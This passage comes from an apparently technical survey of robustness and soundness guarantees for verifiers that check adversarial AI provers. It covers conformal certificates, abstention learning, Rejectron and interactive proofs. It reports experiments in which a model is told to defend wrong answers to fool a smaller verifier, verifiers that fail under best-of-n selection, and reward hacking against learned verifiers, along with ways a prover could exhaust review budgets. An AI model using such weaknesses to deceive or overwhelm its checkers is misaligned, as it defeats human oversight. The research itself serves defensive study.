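| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | no result | no result | no result |

At a radius of 0.14, ProxC needed 51 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and one for the gate. Running the full certificate on the images that the gate declined raised the approved share to 72.4 per cent, at an average of 829 runs. The result at a radius of 0.75 is probably missing because the calibration set was too small. Establishing the permitted rate of 0.08 per cent at that radius takes about 1,200 inputs even with no failures, and the experiments used between 200 and 500.

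For a verifier, this guarantee has two gaps. It bounds the probability that an attack changes a prediction and the gate still approves it, so if the gate approves 56 per cent of inputs, a 5 per cent limit allows an attack to have changed up to 8.9 per cent of the approved predictions. It also does not limit how many approved predictions are wrong, because calibration uses no labels and counts the same wrong answer on the clean and attacked images as a success. At a radius of 0.14, 13.5 per cent of the approved predictions were wrong.

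### Guarantees for weaker adversaries

Some methods get smaller prediction sets by assuming that the adversary does not search for the worst perturbation. One example is probabilistic robustness, which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski contrast with their own guarantee. It requires coverage only on average over random points in the perturbation set, so it gives no protection against an adversary who searches for a rare alteration that makes the verifier fail.

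Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, suggest attacking the calibration inputs before calibrating on them. If the test inputs come from the same attack at the same strength, the calibration and test cases are exchangeable again. The operator seldom knows the strength of the test attack, so they require only that coverage stay within a band, such as 87 to 93 per cent for a target of 90. Their theory gives a range of test strengths that keep coverage within the band. Calibrating on a stronger attack moves this range upwards without widening it.

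The experiments used an attack that takes a single step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. An adversary with a better search method could find more harmful perturbations within the same distance, and the calibration data would not reflect those perturbations.

### Does abstaining make robustness easier?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to answer correctly under one. He uses "detector" to mean a classifier that may abstain. A detector succeeds on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, at every point within ε of x, either gives the correct label or abstains.

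Given such a detector, he constructs an ordinary classifier that never abstains and withstands attacks of half the size. For a submitted input x̂, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂, and return its label if it gives one.
2. If the detector abstains, search the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does label, and return that label.

Suppose the detector succeeds on x and the adversary moves x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search must find a labelled point, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it. Any point it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x, where the detector gives only correct labels. The classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly. Similarly, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

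Conversely, a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2 becomes a detector for attacks of size ε if it abstains whenever some point within ε/2 of the input would get a different label. By this measure, the option to abstain at most doubles the attack radius a model can withstand.

The search in the second step is infeasible for a neural network, so the construction does not yield a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that it still suggests robust detectors may not be much easier to build than robust classifiers, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. He uses it to test whether published results are plausible. On CIFAR-10, a detector with 90 per cent robust accuracy against changes of 8 levels per colour value implies a classifier with 90 per cent against changes of 4 levels,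 but the best known classifier reached only about 79 per cent. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

Tramèr's definition counts abstaining on a clean input as a failure. A verifier that abstains on 60 per cent of clean inputs therefore fails on at least that share, and the classifier built from it may be wrong 60 per cent of the time, which is unremarkable. An operator can thus still make a verifier more robust by letting it abstain more often, as ProxC does when it approves 29 per cent of images at a radius of 0.50. The theorem implies there is no easy way to build a verifier that decides most ordinary cases and also abstains whenever someone tampers with one.

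### What perturbation set fits free text?

All these guarantees require a perturbation set that includes everything the adversary can submit but nothing that changes the true label. Such a set is hard to find when the adversary is a prover that writes its own solutions.

In a written solution, the closest equivalent to a small change in pixels is a small number of edits. But inserting the word "not" or changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. A verifier that gave both versions the same verdict would meet the technical definition of robustness but misjudge one of them.

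Even where small edits are harmless, certificates for text cover very few of them. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics, against an adversary that could insert tokens (words or parts of words). ProxC approved 70.7 per cent of articles with one insertion allowed, 45.2 per cent with two and 4.5 per cent with five. The full certificate fell from 89.3 per cent with one insertion to 14.6 per cent with five, and a prover that rewords a page-long proof makes far more than five changes.

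More fundamentally, the theorems assume that each test input was a clean input, exchangeable with the calibration data, before the adversary altered it. ProxC explicitly assumes that the adversary does not control which clean inputs arrive. But a prover trained against the verifier writes its solution from scratch, and there may be no clean solution near it.

It fits better to define the set of perturbations by which parts of a submission can change than by distance. Suppose the solution stays fixed and the prover may write any commentary around it. The true label then cannot change, however long or persuasive the commentary is. No bound on distance covers this set, but a verifier that never reads the commentary gives the same score at every point in it. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies this idea to network intrusion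 detection by computing the score only from features that the attacker cannot influence. Coverage is then the same with or without an attack, so the operator does not have to raise the threshold.

This would protect a verifier from persuasive messages like those Hu and Su used, but the verifier would lose any useful information in the commentary. It would not protect against the prover's choice of solution. To cover that choice, the set would have to include every text the prover could write. If some correct solution scores close to 0 and some wrong one close to 1, the worst-case scores for both labels are then close to 1 for every calibration case. The threshold is therefore also close to 1, so the verifier returns both labels and abstains almost every time.

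## Abstaining when test inputs are unrestricted

Free text has no natural perturbation set, so a guarantee for a prover that writes its own solutions has to hold for any text. Goldwasser and colleagues proved guarantees for arbitrary test inputs by assuming instead that one fixed rule determines every correct label, that the rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity, and that the learner sees all the unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain.

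### PQ learning

The learner and the adversary move in this order:

1. The learner receives n labelled training inputs, drawn independently from a distribution P, and fixes a classifier h.
2. The adversary, who knows the training data, h and the learner's code, submits any n test inputs.
3. The learner looks at the unlabelled test inputs and chooses where to use h. It abstains everywhere else.

In a simpler version called PQ learning, the test inputs are independent draws from a distribution Q, which can be anything but cannot depend on h. A PQ learner must satisfy

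Pr( abstention rate on P + joint error on Q ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every P, every Q and every rule in the class, once n is large enough. The abstention rate is measured on P because no useful limit is possible on Q. If every test input is unlike anything in the training data, the learner may have to abstain on all of them.

The VC dimension d measures the complexity of a class of rules as the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2, because an interval can contain both, either alone or neither of two points, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

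### Rejectron on a line

Suppose a prover recommends doses of a drug, and a dose is right if it lies between two limits unknown to the verifier. In the training data, the doses between 40 and 60 milligrams were right, and those below 30 or above 75 were wrong. The classifier h labels a dose right if it is between 40 and 60. The batch contains 1,000 new doses, and ε is 5 per cent.

The algorithm Rejectron repeats these steps:

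1. Among all the rules that fit the training labels, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs that h still decides.
2. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

An interval from 30 to 75 also fits the training labels. If more than 50 of the new doses lie in the two gaps (30 to 40 and 60 to 75), Rejectron abstains on every dose in them. Otherwise, it classifies every dose and makes at most 50 mistakes.

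Now suppose every training dose was wrong, so h calls all doses wrong. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training doses. Rejectron abstains on the gap with the most test doses if it contains more than 50, then moves to the next fullest gap. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so h makes at most 50 mistakes. An adversary who submits one misjudged dose hundreds of times only fills up its gap and triggers abstention there. (Tramèr's reduction does not apply to Rejectron, because it needs a detector that is fixed before the attack.)

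### Error and abstention rates

The argument works for any class. The true rule fits the training labels, so if h disagreed with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch, Rejectron would not have stopped. Joint error is therefore at most ε on any batch.

Rejectron also never abstains on a training input, because every rule it compares with h agrees with h there. Each repetition removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε repetitions. An abstention region built from so few simple rules is unlikely to avoid all n training inputs and still cover many new inputs from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on n new inputs from P is at most

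(1/n) · [ (2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ].

A smaller ε means more abstention. Balancing the two gives rates of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.10, both limits are about 7.6 per cent.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can beat √(d/n) for every class by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error falls in proportion to d/n, so halving it takes about twice as much data, rather than the four times needed at the √(d/n) rate.

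Abstention on the test inputs has a weaker limit:

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. One can draw from Q by drawing from P and changing the result with probability TV(P, Q), and in the worst case the learner abstains on every changed input. If the prover submits only texts that never occur under P, the distance is 1 and the bound says nothing.

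A second bound is more useful for best-of-n selection. If no input is more than Λ times as probable under Q as under P, the abstention rate on Q is at most Λ times the rate on P. Best-of-n selection makes no output more than n times as probable, so a verifier that abstains on 1 per cent of ordinary solutions abstains on at most 8 per cent of best-of-8 submissions. Training the model that produces the solutions can make Λ far larger, which weakens the bound.

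Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data, and this rule can be hard to compute. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replace the subroutine with a learner that only has to handle noise in one of the two labels, and show that PQ learning is equivalent to that task. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives further PQ-learning algorithms, whose guarantees for noise-free labels also hold when an adversary picks the test inputs. A cruder learner refuses the whole test batch if it looks too different from the training data, and *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) shows that any PQ learner can be converted into one.

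### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the natural set was capital letters, while the other half of the adversarial set was made from eight misclassified images, one per letter, each copied 3,000 times with a tiny change to one pixel.

SelectiveNet, which uses only the training data to learn where to abstain, had an error of 0.8 per cent on the natural set and a reported error of 77 per cent on the adversarial set. The 77 per cent must refer mainly to the copies, because half of the adversarial set was ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet made almost no mistakes.

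The researchers compared it with URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that needs no labels. URejectron looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and abstains where they disagree. The experiment used a simplified version that trained one classifier to tell training images from test images and abstained on those that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, this version had low error on both test sets and seldom abstained on ordinary letters. The test was easy because thousands of nearly identical images stand out. A prover that repeats one faulty argument in different words would be harder to spot.

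### One input at a time

Many verifiers have to judge each solution as it arrives. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced an early model of this problem in 2008, called "knows what it knows" learning. In this model, an adversary chooses every input, and the learner must abstain unless it is certain of the label.

Requiring a learner to make no mistakes and to abstain only a limited number of times is too strict even for simple rules. Suppose a dose is right if it is below one unknown limit. An adversary who picks the test inputs can always choose a dose within the range where the limit might still lie, so the learner has to abstain. Each label narrows the range but never reduces it to a single point, so the abstentions never end. Later work by Sayedi and colleagues allowed some mistakes, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that intervals remain impossible to learn in such settings.

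Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a less adversarial stream. In each round, the learner receives either a clean input drawn from a fixed distribution or one the adversary has injected, and never finds out which. It predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs.

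With one unknown limit, the learner can use El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy, which abstains whenever the labels so far do not determine the answer. After n clean inputs, at most two of them (the nearest to the limit on each side) would have been uncertain given the others. The clean inputs are exchangeable, so the latest is one of those two with probability at most 2/n. Over 10,000 clean inputs, this adds up to at most about 20 abstentions on average, however many inputs the adversary injects.

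For most classes, a learner that never risks a mistake may abstain far too often. A better learner sometimes guesses, provided that a wrong guess would rule out many of the remaining rules. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, measure the uncertainty in a set V of remaining rules by

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

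where ρₖ(V) is the probability that the rules in V can label k new clean inputs in every possible way, and ρ₀(V) is 1 as long as any rule remains. The parameter β sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. For each input, the learner computes Θ for the rules that give it one label and for the rules that give it the other. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

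Each mistake leaves only the rules with the smaller value, so it reduces Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues also show that the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β. With d = 10, β = 1,000,000 and a million rounds, it makes at most 480 mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most two clean inputs. These bounds hold even if the adversary adapts to the learner.

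### When the clean distribution is unknown

Computing Θ requires exact knowledge of the clean distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that a learner without this knowledge can be forced to make on the order of √T expected errors over T rounds, even for a class with VC dimension 1. Abstaining on a clean input counts as an error. The proof divides the rounds into about √T blocks. In each block, any given input is positive with probability about 1/√T, and the learner cannot tell which inputs are positive, so a prediction is wrong with probability of at least that order. Only one block, chosen at random, is clean, so an abstention is an error with probability about 1/√T. Whether the learner predicts or abstains, each round therefore adds at least order 1/√T expected errors, which sum to order √T over T rounds.

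*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Its method runs many candidate learners, each treating a different set of past rounds as clean, and combines their recommendations. When balanced against each other, mistakes and abstentions on clean rounds both grow roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds.

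Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total to order √(dT), which is the best possible up to a constant factor. For d = 10 and a million rounds, their bound allows about 21,500 mistakes, compared with 480 when the clean distribution is known. A learner can achieve the same order even if it sees labels only for the inputs on which it makes a prediction, as when an operator marks only the work that the verifier has decided.

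These guarantees assume that the adversary fixes its injected inputs in advance. The proof reorders the clean inputs while leaving the injected ones unchanged, which is not possible if the adversary chose the injected inputs in response to earlier clean ones, as an adaptive prover does. Blanchard and colleagues have a result for adaptive adversaries, but only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. With p features, its bound on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for a probe that reads 1,000 values. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against an adaptive adversary.

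### Do the assumptions suit a verifier?

The guarantee assumes that the rule separating correct from incorrect solutions belongs to a known class of limited complexity. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error learner makes the same assumption, which is just as hard to justify here. A linear probe is simple, but the guarantee would require correctness to be exactly a linear function of the values the probe reads. If it reads 4,000 values, the complexity d is 4,001, and limiting both error and abstention to 5 per cent would require about 88 million labelled solutions, whereas Balaji's calibration sets had at most 158 problems.

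The guarantee weakens when no rule in the class is perfectly correct. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of both training and test cases, no learner can guarantee that both error and abstention stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5 per cent when η is 1 per cent.

The rule that determines whether a proof is valid does not depend on who wrote the proof or when. Correct answers to questions about current events do change, as do human preferences. A fixed rule can also fail when the verifier sees only part of the input. If two provers write solutions that produce the same probe values but only one solution is right, no fixed rule on those values can label both correctly.

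Rejectron needs to see a batch of test inputs, so it suits an operator who marks homework or filters training data overnight, but not one who has to approve an agent's next action immediately. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to whole sequences of actions, with an expert taking over when the learner stops. Rejectron's limit on error is an average over the batch, so it does not protect against a dishonest prover who supplies only a few of the solutions.

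Rejectron's guarantee still holds if an adversary adds training examples, provided their labels are correct. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a version of Rejectron can also handle limited random label noise if it has more data. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) analyses random label noise in sequential prediction, but only for rules with a single threshold. Neither result covers a prover that persuades human markers to accept particular errors.

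### Forced abstention

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits joint error rather than selective error. Suppose a prover replaces all 1,000 solutions in a batch with unusual wrong ones. The verifier abstains on 960 and accepts 40. Joint error is 4 per cent, within a limit of 5 per cent, but selective error is 100 per cent because every accepted solution is wrong.

An operator can prevent this by discarding the verdicts whenever the verifier accepts too little of a batch. If joint error is at most 1 per cent and the operator uses the verdicts only when the verifier accepts at least 20 per cent of the batch, selective error is at most 5 per cent. But the prover can then stop all acceptances by pushing the acceptance rate below 20 per cent.

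The sequential model obscures this drawback by not penalizing abstention on injected inputs. Yu and Blanchard allow the adversary to corrupt every round, in which case a verifier that always abstains incurs no penalty. In practice, someone still has to review those cases. Heinzler points out that the learner cannot calculate its own abstention error because it never observes which inputs were injected. An operator therefore cannot easily tell whether a large number of abstentions comes from an attack or from a poor verifier.

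Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a fixed loss to every abstention, so their bound on expected loss rises by that amount times the share of adversarial inputs. If sending a submission to review counts as a loss of 0.5 and 60 per cent of submissions are adversarial, the bound rises by 0.3 per submission. A prover that can submit unlimited work without penalty can therefore use up any review budget, even if none of its errors are accepted.

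## Soundness against every prover compared with calibrated error

Rejectron's guarantee holds for arbitrary inputs, but it assumes that the rule for correctness belongs to a known class of limited complexity. An interactive proof doesn't need that assumption, but it requires a check that catches any false claim with a known probability, whatever the prover does.

### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim and answers queries from a verifier, an efficient program that can choose its queries at random and then accepts or rejects the claim. Amit and colleagues require soundness, the worst-case standard that no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer with probability greater than s. They also require completeness, which means that some honest prover can always get the verifier to accept the correct answer to any question.

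Soundness requires a single verifier, fixed in advance, that works for all provers. A binomial certificate reverses the order of quantifiers, because the operator looks for a threshold that suits each prover after seeing that prover's work.

A certificate also averages over problems and outputs from one source, whereas soundness applies to each false claim separately, and its probability comes from random choices made during the check. Soundness therefore limits the false acceptance rate for every false claim but, like Rejectron's guarantee, does not limit selective error.

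Freivalds' check is a simple example of soundness against every prover. A prover claims that the matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier draws a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column k. Whatever the other entries of t are, at most one of the two possible values of its k-th entry makes the results agree in the row with the error. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. This bound holds even if the prover knows the whole procedure, as long as it has to submit C before the verifier draws t.

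### Why repetition works

With T fresh vectors, a false claim passes every check with probability at most 2⁻ᵀ. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives the same rule for proofs in which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits.

In general, the probability of passing T checks is

Pr(pass 1) × Pr(pass 2 | passed 1) × … × Pr(pass T | passed all earlier checks).

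If every factor is at most q, the product is at most qᵀ. The rounds don't have to be independent, but the bound q must hold in each round after every possible earlier dialogue.

Running a learned verifier repeatedly may not reduce its error much, because it can accept the same wrong solutions each time. Suppose a language-model judge accepts 5 per cent of wrong solutions. If each wrong solution had an independent 5 per cent chance of acceptance on every run, only 0.0125 per cent would pass three runs. If the judge always accepts the same 5 per cent, then 5 per cent pass however often it runs. More generally, let Q be the judge's probability of accepting a particular wrong solution. The share of wrong solutions that pass T independent runs is the average of Qᵀ, which is at least the T-th power of the average of Q, because solutions with a high Q are more likely to survive the early runs. A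 prover can also look for solutions whose Q is close to 1, or use its replies to make the judge more lenient in later rounds.

Repeating a sound check can also protect against a prover who keeps resubmitting. If a prover submits k false claims, the verifier accepts at least one with probability at most ks, where s is the soundness error per claim. Running 25 Freivalds checks on each claim keeps this probability below 5 per cent for a million submissions. By comparison, a calibrated bound needed about 46,000 labelled cases to cover 1,000 draws from one fixed prover.

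### Checks that people carry out

Zhang and colleagues extend this argument to human verifiers, who can make mistakes. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and let c be the lowest probability that the person executes it correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass. The reviewer rejects after one failure and accepts when the value reaches 1/δ. As in the betting method for calibration data, the value does not grow on average if the claim is false, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

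More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the prover may answer badly or the reviewer may make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues consider a review of a 20-by-20 matrix product, with limits of 5 per cent for accepting a false claim and 10 per cent for not accepting a true one. They assume that the prover and the reviewer each succeed about 99 per cent of the time in each round. Five Freivalds checks meet both limits, but four exceed the limit for accepting a false claim and six exceed the limit for not accepting a true one. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but they assume the reviewer does this correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, which is too unreliable to meet the 5 per cent limit. Nobody has measured these success rates in people.

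Random checks are inefficient when a false claim fails few of them. In the conference schedule example, a random check finds a single conflict among 100 requirements 1 per cent of the time. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time needs 332 passed checks to accept at δ = 0.05, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Freivalds' check works well because a single wrong entry affects the result for at least half of all vectors.

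### Prover-verifier deliberation

Sedoc and colleagues use the form of an interactive proof without its guarantee. In their protocol, prover-verifier deliberation, one language model gives an answer with three to five sub-claims and a short argument. A second model then does one of three things:

- It accepts if the sub-claims are specific, checkable and consistent.
- It rejects if it finds a clear error.
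- It challenges the weakest sub-claim. The prover replies, and may change its answer, before the verifier decides again.

Twelve rounds without a verdict count as a rejection. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it, and otherwise abstains.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 the verifier in a test on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Of the accepted answers, 84.2 per cent were correct, compared with 52.2 per cent of the others. Requiring at least one challenge raised the accuracy to 89.9 per cent but cut the acceptance rate from 77 to 65 per cent. A simpler method, sampling eight answers from Sonnet and accepting only when all eight agreed, gave 91.5 per cent accuracy at 72 per cent acceptance, but took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

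The protocol has no soundness proof. Nobody knows the chance that a challenge exposes an error, so there is no known q to raise to the power T. The verifier chooses its challenges by its own judgement and may accept without making any.

Zhang and colleagues later split the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. The table includes 513 multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

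| Test | Prover, verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 85% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 41% |

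The first row implies 93.5 per cent accuracy at 55 per cent acceptance, which does not match the earlier figures for the same pair, so the size of the benefit on GPQA Diamond is uncertain.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the model challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. The stronger pair did better because its verifier accepted far more right answers, not because it caught more wrong ones.

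### Provers told to defend wrong answers

The provers in these tests were defending their own best answers. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which was not told this, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1 per cent). In a second test, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and told it to maintain a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 (9.1 per cent), but the increase could be due to chance.

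Both rates are lower than the 15 per cent for Sonnet's honest mistakes. A likely reason is that honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, while some of the deliberate ones were on easy questions, where a wrong answer is simpler to refute.

These results do not bound the soundness error, which is the highest acceptance probability over all provers and all wrong claims. The tests averaged over 198 claims and covered only two sets of instructions.

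### Learned and execution-based verifiers

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared how learned and execution-based verifiers hold up under best-of-n selection. The task was to reconstruct a short arithmetic program from eight input-output pairs. The execution-based verifier ran each candidate program and counted the pairs it matched. The learned verifier, trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task, predicted that score from the candidate's operations.

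When the execution-based verifier chose, the average share of pairs matched rose from 0.08 at n = 1 to 0.83 at n = 2,048. When the learned verifier chose, the average share peaked near n = 512 and then fell to 0.10, even though the learned score kept rising.

Stronger selection does not always cause a collapse. In a larger replication with about 10 billion possible programs, a weak learned verifier levelled off, while a stronger one was still improving at n = 4,096. At that point, its choices scored 59 per cent as high as choices made by running the programs. The researchers also tested language models that judged Python code without running it. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices achieved 84 per cent of the best available score at n = 2 and 73 per cent at n = 32. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 86 to 82 per cent, could be due to chance.

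Training had a larger effect. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, with one run for each of four rewards. The table gives the average scores at the end of each run.

| Reward | Score from the reward | Score when the code ran |
|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier, never updated | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Learned verifier, updated with a language model's labels | 0.53 | 0.29 |
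| Learned verifier, updated by running 10% of the programs | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Running every program | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Even executing a program is sound only for the claim that it passes the given tests, and only if the machine that runs it is secure. Reddy M and Karmakar saw no program attack that machine in their experiments, but they warn that more capable provers might.

### Where a sound check exists

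Every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question has an interactive proof. However, the honest prover may need too much computing power to be practical, and the claim must have a precise mathematical form.

Soundness against every prover may not cover the claim the operator cares about. *Sable* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a provider ran a particular language model exactly as specified. Even a prover that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes in search of a forgery succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻⁴³. But the proof covers only the computation, so a false answer from the specified model still passes.

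*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies tasks that depend on human judgement or a database, such as deciding whether every passage of a long contract is acceptable. It cites a proof that no efficient protocol works for all such tasks. If the result can depend on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

Sound protocols exist for two special cases. The first is a robust task, whose result stays the same when up to a share ε of the judgements change. A false result must rest on more than that share of wrong judgements, so the verifier can check a random sample. With ε = 1 per cent, about 300 checks find a wrong judgement with probability 95 per cent, however many judgements there are. Checking a contract is not a robust task if one bad clause can ruin it. In the second case, a low-degree polynomial represents the database, and the verifier needs to query it only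 once. This protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power, while some of the protocols for robust tasks are sound against any prover. Both kinds of protocol treat the human judgements or the database as correct, so they do not catch errors in them.

### Combining the two guarantees

Amit and colleagues combine the verifier's soundness with the prover's average performance. Suppose a verifier with soundness error s accepts a share β of a prover's answers. At most s of all the answers are both wrong and accepted, so at least β − s are correct and selective error is at most s/β. With s = 0.1 per cent and β = 20 per cent, that bound is 0.5 per cent. The operator can estimate β by counting acceptances, without marking any answers. If the prover changes, the operator only has to count again.

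Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, accumulate evidence over rounds as Zhang and colleagues do, but they take the bound for each round from calibration data. They collect high-scoring wrong solutions and compare each new score with theirs. The system releases a solution only when the accumulated evidence reaches 1/α, so the probability of releasing anything on a task it cannot reliably solve is at most α. This limit allows for repeated attempts, but it assumes that new failures on such tasks tend to score no higher than the collected ones, whatever has happened before. Taken literally, this means that no new failure can outscore the highest-scoring one in the collection, though an adaptive prover may well produce one that does.

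Small violations compound. If the distribution of the calibrated scores can shift by a total variation distance of ε at each step, and one step can multiply the evidence by at most M, then the limit rises from α to α(1 + Mε)ᵀ after T steps. With α = 5 per cent, M = 5 and ε = 0.05, it reaches 47 per cent after ten steps.

The two guarantees can also cover different parts of a task. Suppose a program translates mathematics questions into formal statements, and a proof checker then checks the prover's formal proofs. The checker cannot detect unfaithful translations, but an operator can use labelled translations to bound the share t that are faulty. An accepted answer can be wrong only if the translation is faulty or the checker accepts a false formal claim, so joint error is at most t + s. This holds for every prover, provided that the questions still come from the same source and the prover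 does not influence the translations. If t is 2 per cent, s is negligible and half of the answers are accepted, selective error is at most 4 per cent. If the prover writes the formal statements itself, it can search for faulty translations that look faithful, and the bound on t no longer applies.
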